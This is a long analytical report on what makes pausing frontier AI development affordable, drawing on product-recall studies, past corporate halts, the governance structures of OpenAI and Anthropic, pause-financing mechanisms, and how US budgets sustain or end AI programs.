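An event study is a way to separate the effect of an announcement on a company's share price from the effect of other news. Researchers compare the share's return over a few days with the return they would have expected from the market's movement, and call the difference the abnormal return. Bernon, Bastl and colleagues (2018) did this in *Product recalls* for 296 recalls that the Wall Street Journal reported between 2005 and 2014.

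| Recalls | Number | Average abnormal return over three days |
|---|---|---|
| All | 296 | −1.9% |
| Drugs | 72 | −4.6% |
| Cars | 150 | −0.8% |
| Risk of death or severe injury | 46 | −6.7% |
| Risk of temporary or minor harm | 55 | −1.1% |
| Company acted early | 98 | −1.1% |
| Company delayed or shifted blame | 136 | −2.5% |

The average recall cost shareholders $363 million, but the median was only $56 million, because a few disastrous recalls raised the average. The gap in losses between companies that acted early and those that delayed could easily be due to chance. Bernon and colleagues cite one earlier study in which investors punished early action more than delay, and another, of Chinese companies, in which they punished delay more.

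*Crisis Management Strategies and the Long-term Effects of Product Recalls* (Liu, Shankar and Yun, 2017) examined 280 car recalls from 2005 to 2015. Companies that started the recall themselves did better in long-term value, according to MSI's *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*.

A recalled car usually goes back on the road after a repair, but a company that withdraws a drug may lose it for good. *Wealth effect of drug withdrawals on firms and their competitors* (Ahmed, Gardella and Nanda, 2002) found that shareholders lost less when many firms withdrew the same type of drug and when substitutes existed. They lost more when a firm abandoned a drug in advanced trials than when it withdrew one already on sale. An AI lab's next model resembles a drug in trials, so a pause may still worry investors even though it leaves current sales alone.

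Competitors usually gain when a company withdraws a product. *The Competitive Effects of Drug Withdrawals* reports that when two ingredients of the diet-drug combination fen-phen left the market in 1997, some patients gave up rival drugs too, but overall use of those drugs rose.

Kim (2023) comes closest to testing whether investors discourage restraint. Using American data on drug recalls and side effects, Kim found that companies under more short-term pressure from the capital markets took longer to recall a drug than companies under less pressure took to recall the same drug. The companies under more pressure also had 10 to 48 percent more reports of harm. Because Kim compared companies on the same drug, the delays can't be explained by some drugs being harder to judge, though the pressured companies may have differed in other ways. The delays did not help shareholders either, since the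 slower companies had negative stock returns.

### What made halting affordable

The table's figures for a frontier lab are based on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, the two growth paths from Cape Fear Advisors, and the assumption that a paused lab's revenue stays level for a year.

| Halt | Sales given up | Replacement | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVS, tobacco | 1.4% of revenue | Health services | Kept selling |
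| Monsanto, wheat | None yet | Other crops | Had no such wheat on sale |
| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, facial recognition | Probably very little | Their many other products | Specialist firms kept selling |
| DuPont, CFCs | About 2% of revenue | New chemicals at higher prices | Soon bound by treaty |
| 3M, PFOS and PFOA | About 2% of revenue | Related chemicals | Took over production |
| Frontier lab, one-year pause | 17–65% of the revenue it would have had | Its existing models | Free to continue |

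Four conditions helped these companies stop: the product was a small share of sales, they had something else to sell, rivals soon faced the same limits, and stopping seemed likely to reduce lawsuits or damage to their reputation. Only the first two applied to all of them. Only DuPont could count on a binding rule that would also limit its rivals, and 3M got much less protection from liability than it might have hoped.

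Well-known halts are a biased sample, because companies that consider stopping a product and decide against it rarely say so publicly. Being able to afford a halt does not make a company likely to choose one. Walgreens was also a pharmacy chain that sold tobacco as a sideline, and it continued to do so.

### A frontier lab under the same conditions

None of these companies stopped work on its main product, but an independent AI lab would have to. The lab could keep selling its existing models, so it would lose no revenue at first, much like Monsanto. But Monsanto was spending less than 1 percent of its research budget on wheat, while a lab's research is mainly for developing its next model. Google and Meta are closer to CVS because they have advertising revenue.

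A lab's existing models are also a weaker replacement than DuPont's new chemicals were. DuPont could charge more for the new chemicals because the treaty was taking the cheap old ones off the market. A lab that paused alone would probably have to cut its prices as rivals released better models.

Rivals' actions therefore matter more to a lab than they did to CVS. A smoker who buys cigarettes at Walgreens does not make Walgreens a better pharmacy, but a rival lab can spend its new customers' money on training the next model, and no law yet stops it. The aerosol restrictions show the risk of rules that bind only American companies, because American producers lost so much of the world market to Europeans who faced no such rules.

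DuPont's later conduct is more encouraging. It supported limits on everyone once it expected to do better under them than its competitors would. Maxwell and Briscoe describe this as an alliance between "the green and the greedy". Critics such as Dave Karpf suspect Anthropic of similar motives. They may be right, but self-interest did not stop the CFC treaty from working, and INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026) credits DuPont's announcement with contributing to the ozone layer's recovery. However, DuPont had replacements within reach, while no lab has a less dangerous product that would earn as much as a more capable model.

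Liability gives a lab some reason to pause, since it cannot be sued over a model it never builds. It would still be liable for the models it had already sold, as 3M was for its chemicals. But liability gives shareholders little reason to consider the worst outcomes, because they can lose no more than their shares are worth. Once damages are large enough to bankrupt the lab, shareholders lose nothing more even if the damages are ten times larger.

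## Financing and ownership structures meant to make restraint affordable

DuPont could afford to give up CFCs because a treaty was about to make its replacements profitable. No such treaty exists for AI, so a lab that wants to be able to pause must give someone the power to order a pause in advance and have enough money to get through it. Sharma wants boards to state in writing who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work restarts and who may override it. Anyone who overrides a pause would have to record the reasons before the release. The labs with the strictest rules do not always have the most cash.

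### OpenAI's capped profits and what replaced them

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a company under the nonprofit's control and sold stakes in it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

A profit cap should weaken the pressure to race, because investors gain nothing from the part of the prize above it. It also makes them pay less for their shares. Take the example lab from earlier, which has a business worth $350 billion and a 15 percent chance of a $6 trillion prize, and suppose its buyers can get back at most three times their money. The most they would pay for the whole lab, X, is then:

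X = 0.85 × $350 billion + 0.15 × 3X

This values the lab at about $541 billion instead of $1.25 trillion. A pause that cut the lab's chance to 10 percent would cost these investors 12 percent of their money instead of 24 percent. But to raise $10 billion, the lab would have to sell 1.8 percent of itself instead of 0.8 percent. A cap of 100 times the investment would make no difference to anyone buying at these prices, so OpenAI's original cap mattered mainly for its earliest backers.

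According to *The OpenAI governance transition*, the capped structure seemed to make investors nervous, and SoftBank made part of its $40 billion investment in April 2025 conditional on OpenAI changing it. In May, OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that the nonprofit would stay in control of whatever replaced it.

In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the shares. The attorneys general of Delaware and California attached conditions, which Delaware News (2025) lists. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can require precautions "up to and including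 halting the release of models", according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. This control lasts as long as the Foundation keeps a special class of stock, called Class N in California Attorney General (2025).

That is a stricter duty than Anthropic's directors have, and it covers every decision the safety committee's members take, as the critics' coalition Not For Private Gain noted with approval. But halting a release saves little money, because OpenAI has already paid for the training. To stop a training run, the Foundation would have to interpret the committee's power to require precautions broadly or rely on the company's directors. When the restructuring closed, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom it describes as an independent voice on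 whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. A September review by Not For Private Gain (2026) set out what OpenAI should publish so that outsiders can judge whether it is meeting the conditions.

The Foundation could order a halt but could not fund one, because its wealth is mostly OpenAI stock. The money would have to come from investors, and OpenAI still needs about $133 billion from them by 2030. Fortune (2026) compares OpenAI's old board with the independent board that Ben & Jerry's kept after Unilever bought it. One critic complained that the Ben & Jerry's board could act "no matter how much damage it would inflict on Unilever", and seven American states pulled almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. In both companies, people with no financial stake could make decisions that others would pay for. OpenAI's staff overturned such a decision in 2023, and investors could similarly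 force a reversal by declining to buy the next round of shares.

### Anthropic's trust, its founders and its employees

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must consider the people its conduct affects as well as profit. This allows its directors to choose a costly pause but does not require them to. People whom a dangerous model might harm cannot sue over how the directors balance these interests, because Delaware law lets only shareholders do so.

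In 2023 Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustee seats. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company designed it so that trustees would have no financial interest. The Trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect four of the seven directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. It can therefore slow Anthropic down mainly by choosing directors who are willing to do so.

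It is uncertain whether the Trust would choose such people. The trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, and one trustee seat is empty. Mowshowitz thinks they look well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. Vacancies can also matter. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), reports that one of the Trust's four board seats was empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking ties.

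The founders' power comes from a single Class F share, held by a company that all seven own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. Issuing more stock cannot dilute that vote. Dario Amodei owns only about 2 percent of Anthropic (The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*), so other shareholders could easily outvote him without this share.

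Class F makes a pause safer for the founders. If Anthropic paused, ran short of money and had to sell shares cheaply, they would lose wealth but keep control. The listing also took away investors' power to choose a director. Before it, holders of voting preferred shares elected one of the seven directors, as loops describes, but the founders' share now decides that election. Anthropic warned buyers that this governance structure might hurt its finances and share value, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). As an example of forgone revenue, the company said it does not make image or video generators because it wants the computing power for research and safety.

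This protection depends on a majority of the founders agreeing. If they cannot, the Class F share votes the way the public shareholders do. With seven founders and a yes-or-no question, a deadlock requires an abstention, but it becomes more likely as founders leave. A pause is the kind of question that might split them, and investors would then decide it. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a board harder to replace quickly (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026)).

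The Trust's critics have long worried that stockholders could overrule it. In 2023, the lawyers who helped design it wrote in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that a supermajority of stockholders could act as a check on the trustees, and that the required majority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust under unpublished terms. On October 22, 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* still called the Trust opaque.

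Anthropic filed the trust agreement four days later. Mowshowitz reads it as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees who aren't founders receive Class E shares, which have no economic rights and vote only on "certain limited matters", presumably including whether to overrule the Trust. If the Trust's directors ordered a pause, the people who could reverse it would therefore be those who would lose the most if the share price fell. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth $20 billion at the offering price.

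Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares in the company. The pledge probably weakens their interest in the share price less than it seems to, because a charity can use its tenth billion dollars nearly as well as its first, while a person can spend only so much on themselves.

Sharma found that ordinary investors can sue to enforce Anthropic's trust agreement only if they hold 10 percent of the relevant voting shares for at least a year and throughout the lawsuit. A stake that size would cost tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement, but it is meant to govern them.

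Anthropic's structure gives much more protection to a pause the founders want than to one they oppose. A legal duty might narrow the difference. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen discuss requiring every AI startup to have a board committee on security and safety. Anthropic already has one, and both of its members are directors the Trust chose, but a voluntary committee is easier to dissolve than one required by law.

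### Cash, patience and rich owners

The simplest way for a company to pay for a pause is with cash it already has. Anthropic's $196 billion would cover several years, but the board can spend that money on more chips instead, as investors expect. A reserve that the company could use only while training was stopped would be more reliable. In the earlier example of a paused Anthropic with steady revenue, a reserve of $20.5 billion would cover the first year.

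A company that spends slowly can also go longer without raising money. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said the company would sell no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. It raised about $3 billion in its first year. At an illustrative $500 million a year, that would last six years, and the company would have no customers to lose in the meantime. But it could not afford nearly as much computing power as its rivals buy, so the plan makes sense only if good ideas matter more than scale. Its valuation also depends entirely on future models, so a long delay would still worry its owners.

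Google and Meta can pay for a pause out of their parent companies' profits, and their managers have the authority to order one, but nobody independent can insist on it. Even a rich parent company may have to raise money from investors. In late October, KSL ran a headline about Meta considering a record $95 billion share sale to fund its AI expansion. A company that had just sold shares for that purpose would find a pause harder to explain.

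Philanthropic owners don't need dividends for themselves, and Anthropic has created something close to such an owner. It put 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund, Lichtenberg reports. The shares were worth $70 billion at the offering price. Bilanz says the fund could give to nonprofits or support Anthropic's mission in other ways. If that support included paying for a pause, and the pause cut the share price by 24 percent, the remaining $53 billion would cover about two and a half years of cash burn in the steady case. But selling so many shares during a slump would lower the price further, and charities would lose whatever money the company used.

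Charitable owners are not always patient either. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls most of the votes in the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk. In October 2025, after the company lost ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, the chair and six other directors agreed to leave because the foundation wanted faster change. A foundation that depends on one company's shares to fund its grants has reasons to want that company to beat its competitors.

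### Money that arrives when a lab stops

Some of Amazon's and Google's funding for Anthropic depends on computing capacity or revenue, which discourages a pause. A lab could instead ask for terms that provide money or relief when it stops training. The windfall clause, discussed below, has named authors, while the other ideas in this section are illustrations borrowed from other industries.

A lab could negotiate compute contracts that suspend part of its payments during a qualifying pause. A milder option would follow take-or-pay contracts for natural gas, which often let buyers collect later any gas they paid for but did not use. A similar right would let a lab restart with computing power it had already paid for, though it would not save the lab any cash during the pause.

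Investors could also promise capital in advance, as they do in a catastrophe equity put. In 1996 the American insurer RLI bought the right to sell up to $50 million of new shares to a reinsurer, on terms fixed beforehand, if an earthquake caused it heavy losses. A similar contract would bring a paused lab the new cash it needed and avoid a down round. Raising $30 billion at an agreed valuation of $1.25 trillion would give the new investors 2.4 percent of the company, compared with 4.8 percent at half that valuation. Banks sell contingent convertible bonds, which turn into shares or lose their value when the bank's capital falls below a set level, but these are a less close model because they reduce the bank's debts without bringing in new cash.

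Rivals could support one another through a shared fund. From 1958 to 1978, several American airlines had a mutual aid pact. If a strike grounded one of them, the others paid it the extra revenue they earned from its passengers, minus the cost of carrying them. In the earlier example, the paused lab lost customers and $27.8 billion in revenue, and burned $48.3 billion in a year. If its rivals kept only the cost of serving those customers, at Anthropic's rate in early 2026, they would pay the lab $23.7 billion, cutting its burn by about half.

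Labs could instead exchange shares. In the earlier two-lab example, a lab that paused alone lost $300 billion of value to its rival. If each lab's shareholders had swapped 10 percent of their company for 10 percent of the other, the same pause would cost the pausing lab's shareholders $240 billion. Either arrangement would need antitrust review, since competitors that share revenue or profits have less reason to compete.

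American nuclear operators own a mutual insurer that pays a plant's owner while an accident keeps the plant shut. An insurer of AI labs would be much warier of a pause that a lab could start whenever it liked, so it would probably cover only a pause ordered by a regulator or triggered by an outside test. It would also have no record of past pauses to use in setting premiums, and an industry-wide pause would bring claims from every lab at once.

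Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, most of them at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the windfall clause in 2020. A lab that signs it promises to give away a rising share of its profits if they ever reach a substantial fraction of the world's output. The clause provides no money during a pause, but it could reduce the reason to hurry by making winning less valuable. That effect looks small. In one illustrative schedule, a lab would pay nothing on profits below 0.1 percent of world output and 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent. By Rolfes's figures, the winner of a $6 trillion prize would need free cash flow of roughly $750 billion to $840 billion a year. If world output is about $120 trillion, that winner would give away around $7 billion, less than 1 percent of its profit.

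### How many months a pause clause would buy

OpenAI needs such arrangements more than Anthropic does. In the earlier example, OpenAI paused for 2027, took in $40 billion in revenue and spent the $145 billion it had planned. OpenAI has not disclosed how much of that spending is compute it owes under contract, so this example assumes $100 billion. The cash equation then gives $40 billion − $100 billion − $45 billion, or a burn of $105 billion a year. The table starts with $100 billion in cash and assumes the same revenue and spending after 2027.

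| Arrangement | Yearly cash burn | How long the cash lasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | $105bn | 11.4 months |
| Investors supply $30bn when the pause begins | $105bn | 14.9 months |
| OpenAI resells half its compute at 50 cents on the dollar | $80bn | 15.0 months |
| Suppliers suspend half the compute payments for up to a year | $55bn, then $105bn | 17.1 months |
| Suppliers suspend half the compute payments without a time limit | $55bn | 21.8 months |
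| Suspension without a time limit, plus the $30bn | $55bn | 28.4 months |

An unlimited clause gives OpenAI a little over ten extra months, and a clause limited to a year gives it fewer than six. Even the unlimited clause adds only about seven months compared with reselling the capacity, which OpenAI might manage without a promise from anyone. If the suppliers only postpone the payments instead of canceling them, OpenAI would owe an extra $50 billion after a year, just when it wanted to start buying compute again.

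### Who would agree to this?

A supplier would worry first about false alarms, because a lab in financial trouble would be tempted to describe its trouble as a safety problem. In the example, declaring a pause relieves OpenAI of $50 billion of payments a year. The contract could require an outside evaluator to confirm the danger and check that training had stopped. It could also suspend only part of the payments, so that a fake pause would still be expensive.

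But a trigger strict enough to satisfy suppliers might not be met in time. In March 2023 the Swiss regulator wiped out about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's contingent bonds as the bank was failing. Bondholders sued, and a Swiss court ruled in October 2025 that the decision had been unlawful. The argument went on for more than two years even though banks have precise capital ratios and an official regulator, and there is no comparable measure of how dangerous an AI model is.

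Suppliers would also want payment for the risk. If they could resell the suspended capacity at 50 cents on the dollar, a year's pause would cost them $25 billion. With a 5 percent chance of a pause each year, a fair charge would be $1.25 billion a year, or a little over 1 percent of the contracts' cost. That seems affordable. But if the whole industry paused, suppliers might find no other customers and lose the full $50 billion, which smaller ones might not survive. So labs are more likely to get these clauses from their largest suppliers, some of which are also their competitors.

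Free riding is a bigger problem for a mutual-aid fund than for a contract, because a lab that stays out can take a paused rival's customers and keep all the revenue. The labs most eager to race have the least reason to join, yet their contributions would matter most. Critics also complained that the airlines' pact let companies wait out strikes instead of settling them. A fund for AI labs would be meant to make a long pause bearable, though members would still want a limit on how long they had to pay.

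Investors who give up control or promise money for a pause may ask for a higher return. Shares with unequal votes offer some evidence. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter of the University of Florida showing that technology companies with such shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with one class of shares trailed by 2.4 points. Buyers may have paid less because they got fewer votes, which would have raised their later returns. Or the most promising companies may have been able to insist on keeping control.

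Uncertainty about a company's governance may bother investors as much as the loss of votes. Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, PitchBook (2026) scored the company's governance at 8.0 but estimated that the filing could move the score to anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard. Anthropic's offering succeeded despite the unusual structure, and the company could set those terms because it did not need the money soon. OpenAI does need money soon, and it would have to persuade investors to commit cash for a pause while it was still struggling to raise $20 billion for growth.

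## Budgets and program momentum in state AI programs

A government AI program depends on a public budget rather than on a share price or funding rounds. In the United States, Congress has to renew most of that budget every year, so in principle it can stop a program by not renewing its funding. But by the time anyone wants to stop a program, companies, universities and officials usually depend on its money and will lobby to keep it.

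### How a US program gets its money

The federal fiscal year begins on October 1, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026. Money for a program normally goes through five steps:

1. The president sends Congress a budget request, which is only a proposal.
2. Congress authorizes the program in a law that sets its purpose and rules, and sometimes a maximum sum. Authorization alone usually provides no cash.
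3. Congress passes an appropriation, which is legal permission for a government body to spend money on a stated purpose.
4. The agency obligates the money by signing contracts or making awards.
5. The Treasury pays the bills as they arrive, often over several years.

Congress often authorizes more money than it later appropriates. The Energy Sciences Coalition (2025), which lobbies for research funding, noted that Congress authorized $9.5 billion for the Energy Department's Office of Science in fiscal 2024. Two years later, Congress appropriated $8.25 billion for the office.

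If Congress hasn't finished its appropriations by October 1, it usually passes a stopgap called a continuing resolution. This funds agencies at roughly last year's level, which protects established programs from cuts, but it normally bars agencies from starting anything new. If Congress passes nothing, agencies without money must halt most of their work. In fiscal 2025 the military spent an entire year on a stopgap for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

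Congress can also stop part of a program by forbidding an agency to spend money on it. The House energy bill for 2027, for example, would bar the Energy Department from carrying out a clean-energy standard for federal buildings. A similar provision could stop a department from training AI models above a given size without affecting its other research. The president can revoke an executive order, but a 1974 law limits the president's power to withhold money that Congress has appropriated.

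Agencies can usually get out of contracts more cheaply than labs can. Most federal contracts let the government cancel at any time, as long as it pays for the work done and the cost of winding down. It does not owe the profit the contractor would have made on the canceled work. A lab that stopped buying under a take-or-pay contract would still owe the minimum payment.

Some appropriations last longer than a year, which makes them harder to stop. A 2025 budget law provided $3.885 billion for nuclear weapons work through fiscal 2029, including $115 million for AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). To stop that work early, a later Congress would have to pass a law taking back the money.

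Congress can take back money much more easily before an agency has committed it. The same 2025 law canceled all the uncommitted money from the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 climate and energy law. In 2026 the administration asked to cancel another $15.2 billion of unspent energy money from a 2021 infrastructure law. An agency with money left over also has trouble explaining why it needs as much next year.

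In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017), Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney found that federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average week. Information technology projects bought in that week received much lower quality ratings. The Justice Department, which could carry over some unspent technology money, showed no such drop in quality. An agency that slowed its AI work for safety reasons could lose whatever money it had not spent by the end of the fiscal year, unless Congress let it carry the money over.

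### What Congress has given the Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department leads the program, which is meant to double the productivity of American research within a decade by connecting AI models, supercomputers, laboratories and data. It mostly applies AI to science, so stopping it would not stop the frontier labs.

The program has no authorizing law of its own. A 2025 bill would give the order the force of law, but the House sent it to a committee. Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy Re-organization* (2025) argues that Congress had already authorized the project in the 2025 budget law, which appropriated $150 million for AI partnerships between national laboratories and companies.

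The administration requested $1.2 billion in fiscal 2027 for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum to run Genesis. The office received nothing in 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The request is less than Anthropic owes for an average week of compute in the year after September 2026.

Both chambers rejected it. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that a Senate draft would instead allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three existing offices. Until December 11 the department was running on stopgap funding at 2026 levels, which included no money for the new office.

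The table compares the request with the House committee's bill, using the Congressional Research Service's figures.

| Program | Appropriated for 2026 | Requested for 2027 | House committee's bill for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum | None | $1,200m | None |
| Office of Science | $8,250m | $7,139m | $8,525m |
| Advanced scientific computing (part of the Office of Science) | $1,116m | $1,104m | $1,175m |
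| Nuclear weapons agency | $25,404m | $32,801m | $27,072m |
| Appalachian Regional Commission | $200m | $120m | $200m |
| Wind, solar and hydrogen research | $480m | None | None |

In every row but the last, the committee stayed within 7 percent of the previous year's figure, whether the president wanted a large increase or a large cut. The president proposed abolishing most of the commissions similar to the one in the table, which supports development in poorer regions, in both 2026 and 2027, but Congress kept funding them in 2026. A program can still lose all its funding if the party in power opposes its purpose, as wind and solar research shows.

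So far, the momentum of older programs has worked against the new AI office. The Department of Energy's fiscal year 2027 request would have given the office $1.2 billion and cut the Office of Science by $1.1 billion. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* describes the $1.2 billion as money moved from science, while the Congressional Research Service says it would have come from unspent infrastructure funds. Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research money, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

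Genesis has continued without the new office's money. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists commitments from more than 15 agencies, which can honor them only with money Congress appropriates. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, partly as computing power and access to their models.

### Military AI and the annual defense bill

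Spending on military AI is harder to measure because the Pentagon spreads it across aircraft, ships, software and intelligence systems. Its 2026 budget request listed autonomy separately for the first time, at $13.4 billion. About $9.4 billion of that was for uncrewed aircraft, and only $200 million was for AI and automation technology itself.

For fiscal 2027, the Senate committee recommended $1,072.7 billion for the activities in its defense bill, almost exactly what the president requested. It added $92 billion above the request for priorities including munitions, missile defense and drones, so it must have cut a similar amount elsewhere. An AI system inside a drone program shares that program's political support and would be harder for Congress to single out than Genesis.

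The National Defense Authorization Act sets military policy and authorizes spending, but the money comes from separate appropriations. The act for 2026 authorized about $901 billion and required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including systems as capable as people. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the act for 2027.

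Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act every year since 1961, so the act is useful to people who want limits on military AI as well as those who want weapons. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress asks lawmakers to add safety, ethical and legal protections to the 2027 version.

### How a program gathers supporters

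Program momentum is the tendency of a public program to continue because jobs, contracts, careers and past spending have built up around it. These began to build up quickly around the Genesis Mission. In July 2026 the Energy Department chose 278 projects involving 142 universities, 157 companies and 16 national laboratories, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The program had $293 million for these awards, or about $1 million per project. Graham (2026) reports in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* that the department added $96 million in October for early-career researchers and a graduate fellowship. Some of those researchers may build careers on the program.

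These ties are still weak. Under the July announcement, the department could withdraw a selection before paying out any money. The Energy Sciences Coalition supported up to $5 billion in extra funding for Genesis and other initiatives, but only after Congress had met the basic needs of the Office of Science.

People also defend programs by citing rivals. The Energy Department justified its $1.2 billion request partly by the need to keep the United States ahead in science and technology. A rival can be a good reason to continue, so a program that survives because of one may not be surviving on momentum alone.

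### Does the money follow legislators' interests?

Contractors often advertise how many states their work reaches, which suggests they think a wide spread wins votes. Researchers have found smaller effects than the practice implies. *The President and the Distribution of Federal Spending* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, compared the same districts over time and found that a district received 4 to 5 percent more federal money when its representative belonged to the president's party.

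*Cardinals or Clerics?* (2016), by Berry and Anthony Fowler, examines whether a seat on a powerful committee brings money to a legislator's district. Legislators who want that money may seek out those committees, so Berry and Fowler compared each district before and after its legislator gained a seat. Most seats brought little extra money. Districts whose legislators chaired appropriations subcommittees did gain, but only from programs under that subcommittee. For Genesis, the chairs of the two energy subcommittees therefore matter more than a contract in every state.

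In *Testing the Parochial Hypothesis* (1991), James Lindsay tested whether legislators vote for weapons programs because their constituents get contracts. He compared votes on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defense program, with the contracts each legislator's constituents received. The contracts had little influence on the votes once he accounted for legislators' political views. His method could miss some of the contracts' effect, though, because contractors also lobby over details that never reach a recorded vote.

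Government agencies also close more often than people think. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that 62 percent of agencies created after 1946 had ended by 1997. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of 175 federal organizations from 1923 still existed in 1973, but its sample included only organizations that had already lasted until 1923. New AI offices are more like the agencies Lewis studied than those in Kaufman's sample.

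### Experiments on throwing good money after bad

Psychologists use the term "escalating commitment" for putting more into a failing project because one has already put a lot into it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked 240 business students to act as a company's financial officer. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research, while others learned that a previous officer had chosen. Staw then told some students that the chosen division had done well and others that it had done badly, and asked them all to divide another $20 million between the two divisions.

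Students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it fail gave that division about $13 million on average, while the other groups gave it between $8 million and $10 million. This suggests that the students responsible for the failure were trying to justify their first decision.

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer studied how money already spent affects decisions. In one test, people imagined running an airline that had spent $10 million developing a plane invisible to radar. The project was 90 percent complete when a rival began selling a better plane. Of 48 people, 41 said they would spend the rest of the money to finish. When Arkes and Blumer left out the earlier spending, only 10 of 60 people said they would spend $1 million on such a plane.

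Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment with real money. They randomly assigned sixty people buying season tickets to a university theater to pay either the full $15 or a discounted price. Those who paid full price attended about 4.1 plays in the first half of the season, compared with about 3.3 for those who got discounts. The difference largely disappeared in the second half.

The radar question mixes money spent with closeness to completion. Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied the two separately in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions* (1993) and found that completion had a strong effect while past spending had almost none. If they are right, a half-built supercomputer would be harder to abandon than an open-ended research program that had cost the same.

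Unlike the students in Staw's experiment, legislators answer to voters and colleagues. A study of banks is somewhat closer to their position. In *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 California banks over nine years and found that banks wrote off more bad loans after their senior managers changed. New managers may also want to blame early losses on their predecessors, but the result fits Staw's experiment and suggests that a program should be easiest to stop after the people who started it have left.

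### The Super Collider and missile defense

The Superconducting Super Collider was to be the world's most powerful particle accelerator, built in a 54-mile ring under Texas. Reagan approved it in 1987 at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion. By 1993 the estimate had reached about $11 billion, workers had dug 14 miles of tunnel, and the government had spent about $2 billion. In June the House voted 280 to 150 to end the project. The Senate tried to save it, but the House voted against it again in October, 282 to 143, and Congress canceled it.

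Michael Riordan, Lillian Hoddeson and Adrienne Kolb describe the decline of the Superconducting Super Collider in *Tunnel Visions* (2015). Congressional delegations from several states supported the collider while their states hoped to host it, but much of that support faded once Texas won in 1988. The Cold War ended, and large contributions expected from Japan never arrived. The 1992 election brought 110 new members to the House, many of whom had promised to cut the deficit, and they had no need to defend a project they had not approved.

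The day before its June vote on the collider, the House voted 216 to 215 to keep the space station. The station provided work in more states and already had foreign partners, which may have helped it survive, though a one-vote margin is weak evidence for any single cause. The $2 billion already spent on the collider did little to protect it, perhaps because more than four-fifths of the cost still lay ahead.

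The Strategic Defense Initiative, started in 1983, aimed to protect the United States from Soviet nuclear missiles, partly with lasers and other weapons in space. In 1987, an American Physical Society panel reported that researchers would need at least another decade to learn whether the lasers and other beam weapons could work. Congress often gave the program a fifth to a third less than Reagan requested, but the program still spent about $30 billion in its first decade.

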